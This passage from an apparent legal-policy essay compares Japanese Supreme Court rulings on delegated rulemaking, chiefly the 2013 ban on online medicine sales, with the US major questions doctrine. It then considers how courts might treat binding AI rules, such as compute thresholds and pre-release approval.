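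In November 1974 the Supreme Court convicted him and fined him 5,000 yen. According to the official translation, the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case charged for violation of the National Public Service Act*, the statute was not unconstitutional just because it let the agency define together the acts that could lead to discipline and those that could lead to prison. The majority thought a reasonable reader could tell that the Diet meant acts likely to damage officials' political neutrality. Four justices dissented, objecting that the Diet had let an agency decide what counted as a crime.

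The majority was very lenient in allowing an agency to define a crime that restricted political speech. Korean judges apply a stricter test when a delegation involves criminal penalties. The Japanese court's reasoning was also somewhat circular, since the words "political acts" don't mention neutrality and the court had to supply that limit itself. It went further in supplying limits in December 2012, in another case about officials' politics. It read the prohibition as covering only acts with a real risk of harming neutrality, and acquitted an official who had distributed a party newspaper. 日野田 (2025), in teaching notes for Hosei University's law school, pairs this case with Sarufutsu. Justice Kagan similarly upheld the American phone charge by reading limits into the statute.

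Japan's Supreme Court has struck down roughly a dozen statutory provisions since 1947, on grounds such as equality, voting rights and freedom of occupation. It appears never to have struck one down for delegating too much power, which the US Supreme Court has done twice.

### The ban on selling medicines online

Until 2009, Japanese companies could legally sell over-the-counter medicines on the internet. The health ministry repeatedly told local governments to steer companies toward selling in person, but many companies ignored the advice because no statute prohibited online sales.

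In 2006 the Diet amended the Pharmaceutical Affairs Act and sorted over-the-counter medicines into three classes by risk. Only pharmacists could sell the riskiest class, and they had to give buyers written information. Pharmacists or registered sellers could sell the other two. Several of these duties applied "as provided by" ministerial ordinance. In February 2009 the minister issued an ordinance that required face-to-face sales for the two riskiest classes. Only the third class, about 33 percent of the market, could still be sold by mail or online.

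Two online sellers sued for a declaration that they had the right to keep selling the first two classes despite the ordinance. They lost in the Tokyo District Court in 2010 but won in the Tokyo High Court in 2012. In January 2013, four Supreme Court justices unanimously ruled for them.

The judgment, Supreme Court of Japan's *医薬品ネット販売の権利確認等請求事件* (2013), accepted that rules on medicines have to rely to a considerable degree on the minister's medical and pharmaceutical knowledge. A deferential court could have stopped there. Instead, the justices gave three reasons for requiring more from the statute:

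- Many people wanted to buy medicines online, both before and after the amendment.
- Experts disagreed about a broad ban, and so did parts of the government. A reform council in the Cabinet Office had urged the ministry to withdraw it, noting that nobody had shown online sales to be less safe.
- The ban substantially restricted the freedom of occupation, which Article 22 of the constitution protects, for companies built around mail-order sales.

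The court held that, in these circumstances, the authority to restrict online sales had to be clear from the act. How clear depended on the scope and degree of the restriction. Judges should look at the act's provisions and take account of the debates that led to them.

The ministry failed this test because the articles it relied on did not require face-to-face sales or mention any need for them. Another article, on methods of sale, had stayed essentially the same since online sales were legal. The ministry's best evidence was the Diet debate, in which a senior health official had stressed the importance of selling in person. But the justices thought this made it harder to explain why the act didn't mention it. If the ministry and the Diet had both wanted a ban, they could have written one, and nothing in the record showed why they hadn't. The court declared the provisions void to the extent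 that they banned all online sales of the two classes.

The ministry had also consulted the public, and 2,303 of the 2,353 comments on mail-order sales favored allowing more of them. The count probably mattered less than the disagreement among experts, because online sellers could easily have encouraged their customers to comment.

### How far it resembles the major questions doctrine

Like the US Supreme Court in the tobacco and power-plant cases, the Japanese justices required clear authority when the ministry claimed a controversial new power under general words. They were also suspicious because the ministry had drawn that power from provisions that seemed to be about something else. It had used its authority over how shops sell medicines to ban selling them from anywhere else.

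But the American major questions doctrine depends on the economic and political importance of the power, whereas the Japanese ruling relied heavily on a restriction of individual freedom. The entire Japanese market for non-prescription medicines was worth about 894 billion yen in the 2014 fiscal year, roughly $8 billion at the time, while the American student-loan plan would have canceled $430 billion of debt. A small Japanese company could use the 2013 ruling to challenge an ordinance that threatened its business, even if the ordinance mattered to few other people. But the ruling would give less help to someone challenging an expensive program that restricts nobody, such as the student-loan plan.

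The Japanese test also requires more support in the statute for a severe restriction, such as a ban, than for a mild one, so a court doesn't first have to decide whether a question is "major." This is closer to Justice Barrett's reading of statutes in context than to Justice Gorsuch's clear-statement rule. Its results are also harder to predict, because the judgment doesn't specify how much clarity each kind of restriction requires.

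Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling reached. In an April 2013 memo, *医薬品ネット販売訴訟最高裁判決の射程範囲について*, 石下 argued that it covered only a blanket ban made by ordinance. In his view, it left open whether an ordinance could ban only the riskiest class, and it didn't address a ban written into the statute, which he expected judges to respect in principle. The constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto read the ruling as a warning that even a statutory ban would face strict scrutiny, according to a summary of his opinion in *「教訓」としての薬事法違憲判決* (2013) by the online sellers' association, 日本オンラインドラッグ協会.

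The Diet soon passed a law that provided a partial test. From June 2014 it allowed online sales of most over-the-counter medicines but required face-to-face sales for a small group that were poisonous or whose safety was still under review. Rakuten, an online retailer, challenged the requirement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court of Japan unanimously upheld it in *Case seeking injunction against designation of pharmaceuticals requiring guidance*. The justices wrote that they should respect the legislature's judgment if it stayed within reasonable discretion. They also noted that the rule affected less than 1 percent of the market and that most of the products would leave the group within a few years. The result fits 石下's prediction better, but it doesn't refute Yamamoto, because the 2009 ordinance had covered about two-thirds of the market.

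### Tax donations and welfare cuts

In June 2020 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a dispute between a minister and a city. Japan's hometown tax program lets people donate to a municipality of their choice and deduct most of the donation from their taxes. Izumisano, near Osaka, attracted huge sums by offering donors generous gifts, against the internal affairs ministry's advice. A 2019 law let the minister decide which municipalities could take part. The minister excluded Izumisano under a standard that took into account how it had raised money before the law took effect.

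The court held that this standard went beyond the delegation. The ministry's earlier advice was not binding, so the minister needed clear authority from the Diet to penalize a city for ignoring it. An AI developer could make the same argument if a future rule excluded it from a program for having once rejected guidance under Article 16. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials from treating people worse for not following guidance.

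The June 2025 welfare ruling concerned how the welfare minister used the legal power to set benefit levels, not whether the minister had that power. Between 2013 and 2015 the ministry cut living allowances by up to 10 percent, partly to reflect falling prices. The court annulled the cuts because the ministry had based the price adjustment on price changes alone, without adequate support from experts, but it refused to award damages. This resembles arbitrary-and-capricious review in US law. The ruling also shows that Japanese judges will examine a ministry's method on a technical subject, at least when that method has cost poor people money.

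### Why few rules reach the courts

The medicines case took almost four years, even though the challenged rule threatened the sellers' main business. Part of the difficulty was finding a form of lawsuit that the courts would accept.

Japanese courts decide concrete disputes and don't review a law or rule in the abstract. Japan has no constitutional court, so a company can't file a direct complaint, as South Korea allows. The usual way to challenge the government is to ask a judge to annul an official act directed at a particular person, such as the refusal of a permit. An ordinance that applies to everyone normally doesn't qualify. The Tokyo District Court (2010) therefore dismissed the sellers' request to void or annul the ordinance itself, and the Tokyo High Court (2012) left that part of the decision in place even though it otherwise ruled for the sellers. The Tokyo District Court (2017)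 also dismissed Rakuten's request to annul the minister's decision on which medicines required face-to-face sales.

The sellers succeeded only because they had also asked for a declaration of their own right to sell. Such a declaration formally protects just the companies that sued, but the practical effect was much wider, because the health minister promised on the day of the ruling to follow it and write new rules quickly (厚生労働大臣, *医薬品のインターネット販売訴訟（最高裁判決）に対する談話*, 2013). American judges still disagree about whether they may cancel a rule for everyone, but in Japan that question can become unimportant when the ministry accepts its defeat.

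The government also settles many legal problems before a rule exists. Ministries draft most of the statutes they later carry out, so they can write the powers they want into the bill. The health ministry drafted the 2006 amendment from the report of its own panel, which had no members from the online trade. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, an office of government lawyers, checks bills and cabinet orders before they go to the cabinet.

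The rules in the medicines, tax and welfare cases were all ministerial ordinances or notices, which the bureau does not normally review. This is only weak evidence that the bureau's review keeps rules within the law, because ministers issue far more rules than the cabinet does. The Supreme Court has also struck down part of a cabinet order, in a 2002 case about allowances for single mothers.

Administrative guidance keeps other disputes out of court, because a company that depends on a ministry for permits may prefer to follow its advice. The online sellers, by contrast, ignored years of guidance, so the ministry had to issue a binding rule, which they could then challenge.

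### What binding AI rules would change

An order under the proposed amendments would be an official act directed at one company, so a developer could ask a court to annul it. To get an answer sooner, a developer could, like the medicine sellers, seek a declaration that a rule didn't apply to it.

Suppose the Diet adopts the outline and lets a cabinet order define which AI is covered, and the cabinet sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Courts would almost certainly uphold the delegation, since a description based on ability to cause serious harm gives more guidance than "political acts" did. A developer would have a stronger argument that the threshold didn't match the statute. If it had trained a very large model that only forecasts the weather, it could point out that the Diet meant to cover AI capable of playing a central role in a disaster, and that the working group had proposed leaving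 out specialized systems with little risk. The cabinet could avoid the problem by adding a test of ability or an exemption.

An ordinance that required approval before release would be much harder to defend. Stopping a company from offering its main product is a more serious restriction than making it file a report, so the ordinance would need clearer authority. A general duty to take safety measures probably wouldn't be enough. The drafting history would also weaken the government's case, because the outline rejects regulating AI development and use as such. If ministers want the power to hold back a dangerous model, they should put it in the bill. The health ministry failed to do this with the power it wanted in 2006.
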